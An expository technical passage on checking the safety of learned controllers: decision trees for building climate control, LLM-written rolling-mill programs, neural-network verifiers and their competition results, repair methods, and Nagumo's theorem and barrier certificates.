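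Compared with the building's default controller, the trees saved 149.6 kWh a month in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson. The best earlier learned controller saved 129.6 and 32.5 kWh. An and colleagues summarize this as 68.4% more energy saved, roughly the average of the gains in Pittsburgh (15%) and Tucson (121%). Combined savings across the two cities rose by about 37%. Switching to a checkable policy did not reduce performance in these simulations.

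The table's too-warm and too-cold rules concern only the tree, so the result holds in any weather, including weather absent from the data. But the rules are weak. For example, a setpoint of 17 °C in a 16 °C room satisfies the too-cold rule, even though 17 °C is uncomfortably cold.

The probability of staying comfortable is estimated from sampled states, and the learned model predicts the next temperature for each sample. If that model is wrong near the edge of the comfort range, the estimate is wrong too. A manager who required a probability of at least 95% would accept Tucson's tree and reject Pittsburgh's, although only Tucson's needed corrections.

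### Leaves that straddle the comfort limit

The algorithm An and colleagues printed misses some violations because it applies the too-warm and too-cold rules to a leaf only if the leaf's whole box lies outside the comfort range. For example, a leaf that covers room temperatures from 19 to 21 °C and sets 15 °C breaks the too-cold rule in a 19.5 °C room, but the printed test skips it because part of its box lies within the comfort range. The correct test, as in step 3 above, is whether any part of the box lies outside that range.

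Such leaves could easily occur because the fitting algorithm puts thresholds wherever they best separate the training examples, which need not be at exactly 20 or 23.5 °C. If a path never tests the room's temperature, its leaf covers all temperatures and straddles both limits.

The error may be only in the pseudocode. The paper's text describes finding the leaves that handle the inputs of interest, which is the overlap test. The conference slides by An and colleagues also show the intended procedure correctly, which is to find each leaf's region and then assert the rule there. The counts of 0 and 88 may or may not include straddling leaves, depending on which version the team's program follows. If it follows the pseudocode, the guarantee does not cover the states just outside the comfort range, which a room passes through first when it becomes too cold.

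A smaller problem is that the printed criteria don't include occupancy, even though the number of people is one of the tree's inputs. In the slides, both rules apply only to occupied rooms, and the reward behind the original controller depends only on energy when nobody is there. Some of the 88 corrected leaves may therefore have been sensible choices for an empty room. Adding "at least one person present" to the region would have kept them out of the check.

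### One step and many steps

The comfort criterion covers future states, but An and colleagues estimate it by predicting only one 15-minute step from each sampled state. They argue that this gives the same answer as predicting any number of steps. If a state passes the one-step check but leads to an uncomfortable room later, the last comfortable state on that path will fail the check. They conclude that the check finds another failure for each one it misses, so the total number of failures does not change.

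However, the one-step check counts fewer failures than the many-step check. The last comfortable state fails both, so it can't also count in place of the earlier states that lead to it. For example, if a bad policy lets the room cool by 0.2 °C in every step and starting temperatures are spread evenly over the comfort range, only rooms within 0.2 °C of the lower limit become too cold in the next step. The one-step check therefore gives a 94.3% probability of staying comfortable, even though every room is too cold after 18 steps, or four and a half hours.

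An and colleagues' trees presumably do far better than this, since they kept rooms comfortable in simulation more often than the earlier controllers did. But an estimate of 94.6% or 95.1% is not evidence of that, because a very poor policy could score about the same.

The argument does work if every comfortable state leads to another comfortable state, because the room then never leaves the range. If the one-step figure is below 100%, it can at best describe how often comfortable periods end. Even that requires the sampled states to resemble those the room reaches under the tree's control, but An and colleagues drew theirs from records made before the tree existed.

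### Repair by editing a leaf

An and colleagues' repair always works for the two proved rules. The middle of the comfort range, 21.75 °C in winter, is above every temperature that counts as too cold and below every temperature that counts as too warm, so the edited leaf satisfies both rules whatever the bounds of its box. Nothing needs retraining, and the other leaves stay unchanged.

The repair is crude, as An and colleagues acknowledge, because it ignores the risk of overshooting. If the leaf covers temperatures on both sides of the comfort limit, the repair also changes decisions for comfortable rooms, which needed no correction. Splitting the leaf at 20 °C first would confine the change to the cold part. The edits also change how the room's temperature develops, so the probability of staying comfortable must be estimated again afterwards.

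A more careful repair would satisfy the rule while changing the tree's behaviour as little as possible. *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2020) does this for a different requirement, that a classifier treat groups of people equally. The method uses a solver to search for a repaired tree, and guarantees that the change in behaviour is at most α times the smallest change needed to meet the requirement. The user can choose any α above 1. In principle, engineers could use the same search for a controller, with safe actions as the fixed requirement.

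Editing is possible because a one-step property identifies both the faulty leaf and an acceptable action. When a failure only appears many steps later, it is often unclear which leaf caused it. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) therefore retrain the tree, starting half of the training runs from states that led to failures in a closed-loop check. Their check uses the same box intersections at each step, which they note are exact for axis-aligned trees. Removing redundant nodes does not change a tree's actions, but it slightly changed how many steps they could verify, because of rounding errors near the splits.

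Other recent work on buildings has aimed at readable controllers that engineers could check in this way. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) trains trees to control heat pumps. Differentiable trees normally blend their branches smoothly during training, so a box check applies only after each split has become a plain yes-or-no comparison. *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis* (Razzano, Brandi and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from a learned controller for buildings with several zones and compares them with the standard control sequences of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. *In Search of Trees* searches directly for an optimal tree instead of copying another controller.

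### Tables, rule lists and programs

A lookup table works like a tree whose boxes all have the same shape. If the controller uses one entry for a whole cell, the engineer checks each cell as if it were a leaf. Some tables instead store a score for each action at the grid points and interpolate between them. With linear interpolation along each variable, the difference between two actions' scores is largest and smallest at corners of the cell. If braking scores higher than coasting at every corner, it therefore scores higher everywhere inside, so the engineer only needs to check the corners. The number of cells in a table grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem a tree can often avoid by using large boxes where the decision is simple.

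A rule list controller applies the first rule that matches the state, so each rule covers only states that no earlier rule matches. Those states may not form a box, but an engineer can divide them into boxes and check those. Editing one rule can change the region of every rule below it, so repairs need more care than in a tree.

A forest is harder to check than a single tree because it combines the outputs of many trees, so its action depends on which leaf the state reaches in every one of them. Ten trees with 100 leaves each have 100¹⁰ combinations of leaves, although many of those describe empty regions. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) found that Veritas, a tool made for such ensembles, was much faster than the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi. Their test problems included a logistics application at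 Airbus.

Some trees have formulas in their leaves instead of fixed actions. *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (2025) fitted trees of this kind for a chemical reactor. If a formula is linear, its extreme values over a box are at the corners. If it is nonlinear, the checker needs guaranteed bounds on its values or a solver.

A decision tree divides the states into boxes within which its action is constant, so a check never has to split a box to find a single action. Not every policy with rules supplies such boxes. In *MAGNets*, Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024) use the term "rule list" for a set of linear equations that combine the outputs of several small neural networks. To check such a policy for a car that has to climb out of a valley, they divided the car's positions and speeds into a grid of 252 boxes. In some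 boxes the check could not narrow the policy down to one action, and those needed further splitting.

Short programs are similar to decision trees. Each route through a program's if-statements is like a path to a leaf, but the conditions and outputs can be any calculation. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, checked 174 Python programs written by a language model to control a simulated steel-rolling mill, which flattens a hot slab in a series of passes. For each pass, a program chooses how much to reduce the slab's thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll. They translated the programs into logical constraints and used Z3 to prove that, for every valid input, none of the 174 programs rolls the slab thinner than its target, exceeds the limit on the reduction in one pass, or chooses a negative reduction. The complete audit, including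 other checks, took a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

The translation was the weak point. The translator can't handle some Python code, such as operations on arrays, so Siboni and colleagues tested the rules that depend on such code on 207 inputs instead of proving them. One of these rules is that a thicker slab should never get a smaller reduction. The tests found 13 programs that broke it, but missed a violation in the best program. An earlier version of the translator kept an outdated value for the reduction when it met code it couldn't translate, so Z3 "proved" the rule for 63 programs, including the best one. Those proofs were valid for the mistranslated code but didn't apply to the actual programs. Siboni and colleagues found and fixed the bug when they ran the audit on all the programs. A plain decision tree has less of this risk because its checker only has to read thresholds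 and actions.

The three proved rules also restrict only the chosen reduction, not the forces that result from it, so the best program could still exceed the mill's force or torque limits. It did so 13 times on 81 test jobs, compared with four times for a simple hand-written controller.

The same program failed to finish five of 42 jobs outside the conditions used to develop it. In one of them, it had to roll a slab down to 2 mm but got stuck at 5.400015 mm. The largest reduction available was 3.4 mm, 0.000015 mm too little to finish in one pass, so the program skipped its finishing step and output a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab's thickness didn't change, and the program repeated the same output until time ran out. This broke none of the three rules, because the slab never became too thin. Siboni and colleagues point out that checking one more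 one-step property would have exposed the fault: if at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm pass, the program must reduce the slab by at least 1 mm.

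## How is a neural network checked over the same region?

As with a tree, checking a neural network means determining whether any input in a given box produces a forbidden output, but the network has no list of leaves to go through. If no input does, the one-step property holds throughout the box. Many policies score each action and choose the one with the highest score. For such a policy, when the robot has an obstacle ahead, a counterexample is a sensor reading in the box for which "forward" scores at least as high as both "left" and "right".

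The methods are easiest to follow on a network small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the braking car uses this one:

A = ReLU(v − d/4)

B = ReLU(v − d/2 + 1)

u = A − B

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A and B are the network's two neurons. The car brakes if u is at least 6.5 and otherwise coasts. The property requires the car to brake at every speed v from 18 to 20 m/s and every gap d from 40 to 44 m. All the states in this box are recoverable, and at 20 m/s the box includes the whole boundary band, from 40 up to 42 m.

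### Linear pieces

A neuron is *active* if the input to its ReLU is zero or more, and *inactive* otherwise. Once an engineer knows which neurons are active, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs. In the box, the input to A is never below 18 − 44/4 = 7, so A is always active. B changes from active to inactive along the line d = 2v + 2. The output is u = v − d/4 where B is inactive and u = d/4 − 1 where B is active. The box therefore contains two linear pieces, and the line between them is slanted, unlike the cuts in an axis-aligned tree.

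The number of pieces can grow very quickly. Each neuron has two possible states, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Most of these never occur. If the 300 neurons form a single layer and the network has five inputs, there are at most about 20 billion pieces, which is still far more than the 1,646 leaves of the Tucson tree.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two networks with the same layout. In the first, every weight is 1, 0 or −1, and a patient reader can work out that the network returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 9.026 for the inputs 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It seems to compute roughly the same function, but a few examples can't show how far off it is on other inputs.

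### Why no method is always fast

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proved that the question at the start of this section is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds a solution quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Earlier researchers tried to prove the same claim by guessing an input and running the network on it, but they didn't show that a suitable input could always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are active. This leaves a linear program, a problem with only linear constraints, which computers can solve efficiently. All the difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs, and the problem can be solved efficiently if their number stays below a fixed limit. Without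 such a limit, the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

In practice, this means that any verifier will probably run out of time on some networks, though not necessarily on most. The annual competition for these tools includes a set of 100 networks that encode logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, much like the networks in the hardness proof. In 2026, four tools solved all 100.

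The result also explains why a verifier's counterexample requires less trust than a report that there are no counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input. There is no known way to check the other answer as quickly, so the engineer has to trust the verifier or have it produce a proof that another program can check.

### Exact encodings

One approach is to hand the whole network to a constraint solver. The weighted sums are already linear equations, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Sälzer and Lange describe a standard encoding that gives each ReLU a switch z, which is 0 if the neuron is active and 1 if it is inactive. For neuron B, the constraints are:

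v − d/2 + 1 = B − s

0 ≤ B ≤ 1 × (1 − z)

0 ≤ s ≤ 3 × z

If z is 0, s must be 0 and B equals its input. If z is 1, B must be 0 and s equals the size of the negative input. The constants 1 and 3 come from the box, where B's input lies between −3 and 1.

The engineer adds the negation of the property, u < 6.5, and asks the solver for a solution. With z = 1, u equals v − d/4, which is lowest at 18 m/s and 44 m, where it is 7. With z = 0, u equals d/4 − 1, which is at least 9. The true minimum of u over the box is therefore 7, so no counterexample exists and the property holds.

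With hundreds of neurons, a solver can't try every combination of ReLU states, so it has to rule out many at once. When NeuralSAT, one of the tools in the competition, finds that a few ReLU states contradict each other, it records the conflict and skips every combination that contains them. Reluplex, an early solver tested on aircraft networks, also searches over ReLU states.

### Interval bounds

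A much faster method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The speed lies in [18, 20] and the gap in [40, 44], so the input to A lies in [7, 10] and the input to B in [−3, 1]. After the ReLUs, A lies in [7, 10] and B in [0, 1]. Subtracting the largest B from the smallest A gives 6, and subtracting the smallest B from the largest A gives 10, so u lies in [6, 10].

This range is an over-approximation: it contains every value u can take and possibly others. A range entirely above 6.5 would prove the property, and one entirely below 6.5 would show that every state in the box violates it. This range includes values on both sides of 6.5, so it doesn't show whether the property holds.

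The range is too wide because the method bounds A and B separately, even though both depend on the same speed and gap. A is smallest at 18 m/s and 44 m, while B is largest at 20 m/s and 40 m, and the car can't be in both states at once. Each later layer combines ranges that are already too wide, so interval bounds on a deep network are often useless unless the box is tiny.

### Linear relaxation

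CROWN and related methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. They replace each uncertain ReLU with two straight lines, one that never goes below it and one that never goes above it. If x is the input to B, it lies between −3 and 1, and the upper line runs from 0 at x = −3 to 1 at x = 1. This gives

B ≤ (x + 3)/4 = (v − d/2 + 4)/4

and therefore

u ≥ (v − d/4) − (v − d/2 + 4)/4 = 3v/4 − d/8 − 1

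Speed and gap now each appear only once, so the lowest value is easy to find. It is 13.5 − 5.5 − 1 = 7, at 18 m/s and 44 m. This proves the property in a single pass, which interval bounds failed to do. The bound equals the true minimum because the line touches the ReLU at that corner. In larger networks, the lines usually differ from the ReLU at many neurons, which makes the bound looser.

An upper bound on u needs a lower line for B, which can be any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1, because these lines all stay at or below the ReLU. A slope of 0 or 1 gives an upper bound of 10, no better than the interval method. A slope of ½ gives 9.5, the true maximum. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically by adjusting them in whichever direction tightens the bound.

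### Branch-and-bound

If a bound is too loose to decide the question, the verifier can split the problem into smaller ones and bound each separately. This is called *branch-and-bound*. Splitting the box at a gap of 42 m is enough to make plain interval bounds work:

| Part of the box | Range of A | Range of B | Lower bound on u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from 40 to 44 m | 7 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 6 |
| Gap from 40 to 42 m | 7.5 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 6.5 |
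| Gap from 42 to 44 m | 7 to 9.5 | 0 | 7 |

Both halves have a lower bound of at least 6.5, so the network brakes everywhere in the box. Splitting the nearer half again, at 19 m/s, would raise its bound to 7.5 and give the exact minimum of 7 for the whole box.

The amount of work depends heavily on how close the network comes to breaking the property. If the true minimum is well above the threshold, a loose bound may suffice, but if it is just above, the verifier may need to split the box many times before every bound clears the threshold. If the property is false, splitting cannot prove it, so most tools also search for counterexamples. They often start from a random input and repeatedly move it in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation.

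Splitting the input ranges works well when a controller has few inputs. Halving each of five ranges gives 32 boxes, but halving the range of every pixel value in a small colour image gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. For networks with that many inputs, tools split on neurons instead, treating a neuron as active in one subproblem and inactive in the other. Each choice removes a ReLU and adds a constraint, and a method called β-CROWN uses that constraint when it computes bounds. In the example, splitting on B yields the two linear pieces directly. With many uncertain neurons, the number of subproblems can still double with every split.

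The best tools process many subproblems at once on a graphics processor and try to avoid unnecessary ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that discards the parts of a subproblem already known to be safe. The method's developers reported that this more than halved the problem size and running time on one set of control problems.

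### What the tools can prove in 2026

The latest results come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen tools ran on rented cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 cases, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound, settled 3,164 cases (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

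A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, shows how much the splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample, then runs CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if neither is conclusive. It settled 1,551 cases, about half as many as the winner. On a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, it settled 15 of 60 cases, while nine tools that could refine their bounds settled all 60.

The winner's results on selected sets of problems show that a network's size is a poor guide to the difficulty:

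| Network | Inputs | Parameters | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic "lattice" networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 of 32 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Stability of a quadrotor drone | 6 | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

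The large image classifier was manageable partly because some of its properties allowed only one pixel to change. The quadrotor problem has only 275 parameters, yet only two tools settled more than nine of its 80 cases. Transformers are hard to verify because their attention mechanism, which weighs parts of the input against each other, multiplies varying quantities together and so can't be split into linear pieces.

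On another set of image classifiers, the winner settled only 38 of 60 cases. This is not a typical success rate, because the organizers picked these cases partly because they had been hard for the same tool before. In the organizers' earlier run of the tool on 60,000 cases from the same six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case, about 5% timed out.

Many controllers take only a handful of numbers as input, so these tools can handle them. The top three entries settled all 186 cases in a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, usually within seconds. Marzari and colleagues got similar results on reinforcement-learning policies for simple control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft. Tools based on bounds consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

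Policies that work from camera images are harder to check. For one of them, the taxiing controller, researchers added a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, so tools can check it easily. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

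### Wrong answers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as wrong. The winner gave one such answer, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate gave 955, partly because a late bug corrupted Agate's counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although an AI coding assistant wrote it in two months under its developers' direction.

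A wrong proof is harder to catch than a wrong counterexample because it is exposed only if someone else finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, 77 more than the winner. The designers of that set had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so if some of ACT's proofs are wrong, the score wouldn't show it. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. To catch wrong proofs, the competition also includes a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The winner made its only error on that set.

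Rounding causes a subtler problem, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result and different machines may add the same numbers in a different order. In a new set of 50 cases about adaptive cruise control, the winner reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one case must have received opposite answers, yet no tool lost points. This is probably because a counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001 earns full points but doesn't count against a tool that claims a proof.

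An engineer can avoid most of this uncertainty by proving a slightly stronger bound than necessary. In the car example, splitting the box once gives a lower bound of exactly 6.5, so a tiny rounding error could invalidate the proof. Linear relaxation gives 7, which leaves ample margin for such errors. The tool PyRAT also accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Finding all the unsafe states

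A standard verifier stops at the first counterexample, but an engineer often needs to know where else the network fails. Suppose the property for the car also covered speeds down to 16 m/s. The verifier might report that the network coasts at 16 m/s and 40 m, where u is 6. A method that enumerates all violations would find that the network coasts wherever v is below 6.5 + d/4. That region makes up a quarter of the larger box, and its top speed is 17.5 m/s. The car needs only 31 m to stop from that speed, so coasting is harmless throughout the region. The engineer can then conclude that the requirement was too strict and the network doesn't need fixing.

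Exact enumeration is harder than finding one counterexample. Marzari and colleagues describe it as #P-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem. For a network that gives vertical collision-avoidance advice, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three-quarters. Approximate methods found most of the unsafe region much faster:

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
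|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Joining another aircraft in formation | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

PREMAP had an error of zero in these tests. The other two methods rely partly on random samples, and their errors were at most 0.5%. All three missed between 9% and 25% of the unsafe region. These results are good enough for finding out what kind of mistake a network makes, but they don't prove that the remaining states are safe. That would require an over-approximation, which contains every unsafe state even if it includes some safe ones.

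Other methods bound the probability of an unsafe action instead of trying to rule it out. PT-LiRPA, for example, combines linear relaxation with probabilistic reasoning and doesn't require the engineer to assume a particular pattern of sensor noise. The resulting bounds are often tighter and can be computed for larger networks. But a small probability can be misleading at the boundary. The faulty policy described earlier, which crashes in one approach out of 200 at 20 m/s, would pass a requirement that at most 1% of the boundary band be unsafe.

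### Repairing a network

The usual response to a counterexample is to train the network further on it and similar states. Marzari and colleagues suggest using the enumerated regions for this, because they show where more training data would help most. The competition results are weak evidence that such retraining can work. One of the control problems includes networks before and after fine-tuning. Six of its 12 cases had counterexamples and the other six were proved safe, as expected if fine-tuning had fixed every network, but Ladner and colleagues don't say which cases failed.

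Retraining gives no guarantee, because a network's weights affect its decisions in many states at once. The car's small network shows what can go wrong. Suppose a new rule forbids braking at 20 m/s when the car has more than 50 m of clear road. The network breaks this rule because it brakes from 54 m at that speed. Changing the weight ¼ in neuron A to 0.3 fixes this, and the car now brakes from 45 m, which is still early enough.

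But the same weight also affects the car's behavior at 30 m/s, where the boundary band runs from 90 to 93 m. The original network brakes everywhere in that band, with u between 6.75 and 7.5. After the repair, u is at most 3, so the car coasts through the band and can no longer avoid the crash. The repair also invalidates the proof for the original box, since u is now 4.8 at 18 m/s and 44 m. Rechecking only the new rule would have missed both changes, so every property has to be verified again after any change to the weights, whereas editing one leaf of a decision tree doesn't change the others.

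Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and add a patch that overrides the network in a small region. The network's decisions elsewhere stay the same, so one-step proofs about other regions remain valid. But the patch's different actions lead to different states later, and the network may handle some of those badly.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes ReachECO, a method that searches for replacement actions when a check of the controlled system fails, taking into account the behaviour that would follow from each. The repair procedure is guaranteed to finish, and an exhaustive version finds a repair whenever one exists within its simplified model of the system. The method needs a lot of computation when it has to look many steps ahead, and a controller that was very unsafe to begin with may need many patches.

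A network can also need repair because its surroundings have changed. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) tests whether, when a new obstacle appears after a controller is in use, repairing only the region around it restores safety efficiently and preserves normal performance better than retraining for the whole state space. A larger repair region changes the amount of computation needed, so choosing the region is part of the repair problem.

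## When is checking the edge of the safe set enough?

The small network from the previous section provably brakes in every state in the box checked there, but it never brakes when the gap is below 30 m. A car approaching at 20 m/s therefore slows to about 14 m/s, then coasts the last 30 m into the obstacle.

Engineers can rule out such failures without following every run by finding an *invariant set*, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If it contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system stays safe forever. A system that moves continuously can only leave a set by crossing its edge, so it may be enough to check the policy there.

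### Nagumo's theorem

Mitio Nagumo published the basic result in German in 1942. Menner and Lavretsky translated it into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024) because so much recent work on safety-critical control depends on it. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), other mathematicians rediscovered it around the 1970s, and engineers seem to have done so again in the 2000s.

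The theorem concerns a system whose state x changes continuously at a rate f(x), which includes the policy's action. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) states it for systems in which each starting state has exactly one possible future. In such a system, a closed set (one that includes its own edge) is invariant if and only if the motion at every point of the edge leads into the set or along the edge.

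Engineers usually describe the set with a function h that is positive inside, zero on the edge and negative outside. The condition then becomes

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0

For the braking car, h = d − v²/10 describes the recoverable states. The gap d shrinks at the rate v, and the speed falls at the braking rate a, so

dh/dt = −v + va/5

Full braking (a = 5) gives zero, so the car moves along the edge. Coasting at 20 m/s gives −20, so the car leaves the safe set. If the car brakes fully at every point of the edge, it stays recoverable whatever the policy does further inside.

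The theorem needs two further conditions, both important in practice. One is that the gradient ∇h must not be zero anywhere on the edge. For example, the function (d − v²/10)³ describes the same set, but its rate of change is zero everywhere on the edge, so even a coasting car would pass the test.

The other condition is that each state has only one possible future. Consider a policy that brakes exactly on the curve d = v²/10 and coasts on both sides of it. It passes the test at every point of the edge, but the equations of motion also allow the car to coast straight across, because it then departs from the policy for only a single instant. Most versions of the theorem exclude such cases by limiting how abruptly the motion can change from one state to the next. Decision trees break this limit wherever they switch actions, as do networks that pick the highest-scoring action. The theorem still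 applies to them if they switch some distance away from the edge, for example if the car brakes throughout a thin strip on both sides of the curve.

### Barrier certificates and control barrier functions

For most systems, nobody has a formula for the recoverable states. An engineer can instead look for a *barrier certificate*, a function h that is at least zero in every starting state, is negative in every unsafe state, and meets Nagumo's condition where h = 0. The set where h ≥ 0 doesn't have to include every recoverable state. For the car, h = d − v²/8 also works. It excludes some recoverable states, but full braking now makes h rise at a rate of v/4, so the motion at the edge points inward with some margin.

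The simplest function, h = d, does not work, even though it is negative exactly when the car has crashed. At d = 0, a moving car has dh/dt = −v however hard it brakes, because braking changes the speed immediately and the gap only later. For systems with actuator limits, *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* derives a series of further sets from the original safe set. A controller can then keep the system inside the intersection of all of them.

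A barrier certificate belongs to one particular closed loop. A *control barrier function* is independent of the policy, since it only requires that a suitable action exist. In each state, at least one available action must give

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the edge this is Nagumo's condition. Inside the set, h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (2024) explains that conditions on the edge alone are difficult to implement, which is why researchers extended them to the whole set.

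Suppose the car's brakes can deliver any deceleration from 0 to 5 m/s², and let α(h) = h, with time in seconds. At 20 m/s, the condition becomes a ≥ 5 − h/4:

| Gap at 20 m/s | h | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 42 m | 2 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |

Ames and colleagues show that this condition doesn't exclude any set unnecessarily. If the set is closed and bounded, the gradient isn't zero on the edge, and some sufficiently smooth policy keeps the system inside, then h is a control barrier function on that set. They also point out that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly outside, a policy that meets the condition drives it back, but this requires actuators with some strength to spare. At 20 m/s and 39 m, the formula requires the car to brake at 5.25 m/s², which it can't do.

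### Controllers that act at intervals

Nagumo's theorem assumes that the policy can react at every instant, but the braking car's controller decides only every 0.1 s. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s, where the edge of the safe set is a gap of 40 m, and the controller brakes at gaps up to 40.1 m and coasts beyond that. This would be safe in continuous time because the car brakes on the edge and in a thin strip around it. But the car can coast from 41 m to 39 m between two decisions, so the check has to cover the boundary band from 40 m to 42 m.

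The same argument works for other systems. Let δ be the most that h can fall in one period, from any state in the safe set and under any action. The engineer checks that in every state with h between 0 and δ, the policy's action keeps h at zero or above at the next decision. In the remaining safe states, h is greater than δ, so no action can bring it below zero in one period. A system that starts in the safe set is therefore still in it at every later decision.

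For the car, δ is 0.1v, or 2 m at 20 m/s and 3.6 m at 130 km/h. Using 3.6 m at all speeds would be simpler, but the band would then include states where coasting is harmless, such as 43 m at 20 m/s. With that wider band, the check should test whether the next state is recoverable rather than whether the car brakes. The leaf-by-leaf check of the car's decision tree covered exactly the 0.1v band, which is why the repaired tree is safe over whole runs and not just at each step.

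The band gets thinner as decisions become more frequent. At 20 m/s, it is 20 m wide with one decision a second and 20 cm wide with 100 decisions a second. Nagumo's theorem covers the limit in which the band shrinks to a curve. The argument only covers the moments of decision, so for some systems the engineer must also show that the state can't leave the safe set and return between decisions. The car can't leave and return in this way because its margin never rises between decisions.

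Checking only the edge saves less as the number of state variables grows. With 100 values per variable, a two-dimensional grid has 10,000 cells, of which 396 are on the edge. A six-dimensional grid has a trillion cells, and 114 billion of them are on the edge. The saving drops from a factor of 25 to about 9, and the edge is still far too large to check cell by cell.

### Disturbances and measurement errors

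Disturbances can move the edge. Suppose the car's maximum braking varies unpredictably between 4.5 and 5 m/s². On the old edge, braking at 4.5 m/s² gives dh/dt = −0.1v, so the car leaves the set even under full braking. The engineer has to use the smaller set d ≥ v²/9, whose edge at 20 m/s is at 44.4 m instead of 40 m. The band to check then runs from 44.4 to 46.4 m.

A measurement error doesn't move the edge, but it widens the range of inputs the policy may receive there. If the distance sensor can be off by half a metre in either direction, the policy has to brake at every reading from 43.9 to 46.9 m. An error in the speed reading also widens the range of speeds the policy may receive.

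*Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) proves a stricter version of the theorem, in which invariance survives small disturbances added to the motion. In the car example, full braking along d = v²/10 leaves no margin, because any loss of braking turns the motion outward, while full braking along d = v²/9 points strictly inward. To find out whether the system can withstand a particular gust of wind, an engineer still needs a bound on the gust and a calculation like the one for the brakes.

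### Neural policies and neural barriers

If h is known and only the policy is a neural network, the methods from the previous section apply directly, as long as the boxes they check cover the entire band. The small network from the start of this section brakes on the curve d = v²/10 only at speeds between about 17.3 and 31.8 m/s. At v = 10 m/s and d = 10 m, its output is 1.5, below the 6.5 needed to brake.

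More often, h is unknown too, and researchers train a second network to serve as the barrier. The verifier then has to check the barrier network's gradient as well as its value. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant within each linear piece, so the verifier only has to check the pieces that the edge h = 0 passes through. The kinks where pieces meet are harder to check because the gradient doesn't exist there.

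Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example in which the kinks are decisive. The set is a diamond, h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, and the control u acts only on x₁:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂

On each of the four sides, some value of u satisfies the condition, so a check that ignores the corners passes. But at the top corner, x₂ rises at a rate of 5 regardless of u. Just to the right of the corner, u would have to push hard to the left, and just to the left of it, hard to the right. No single action does both, and the system escapes through the corner.

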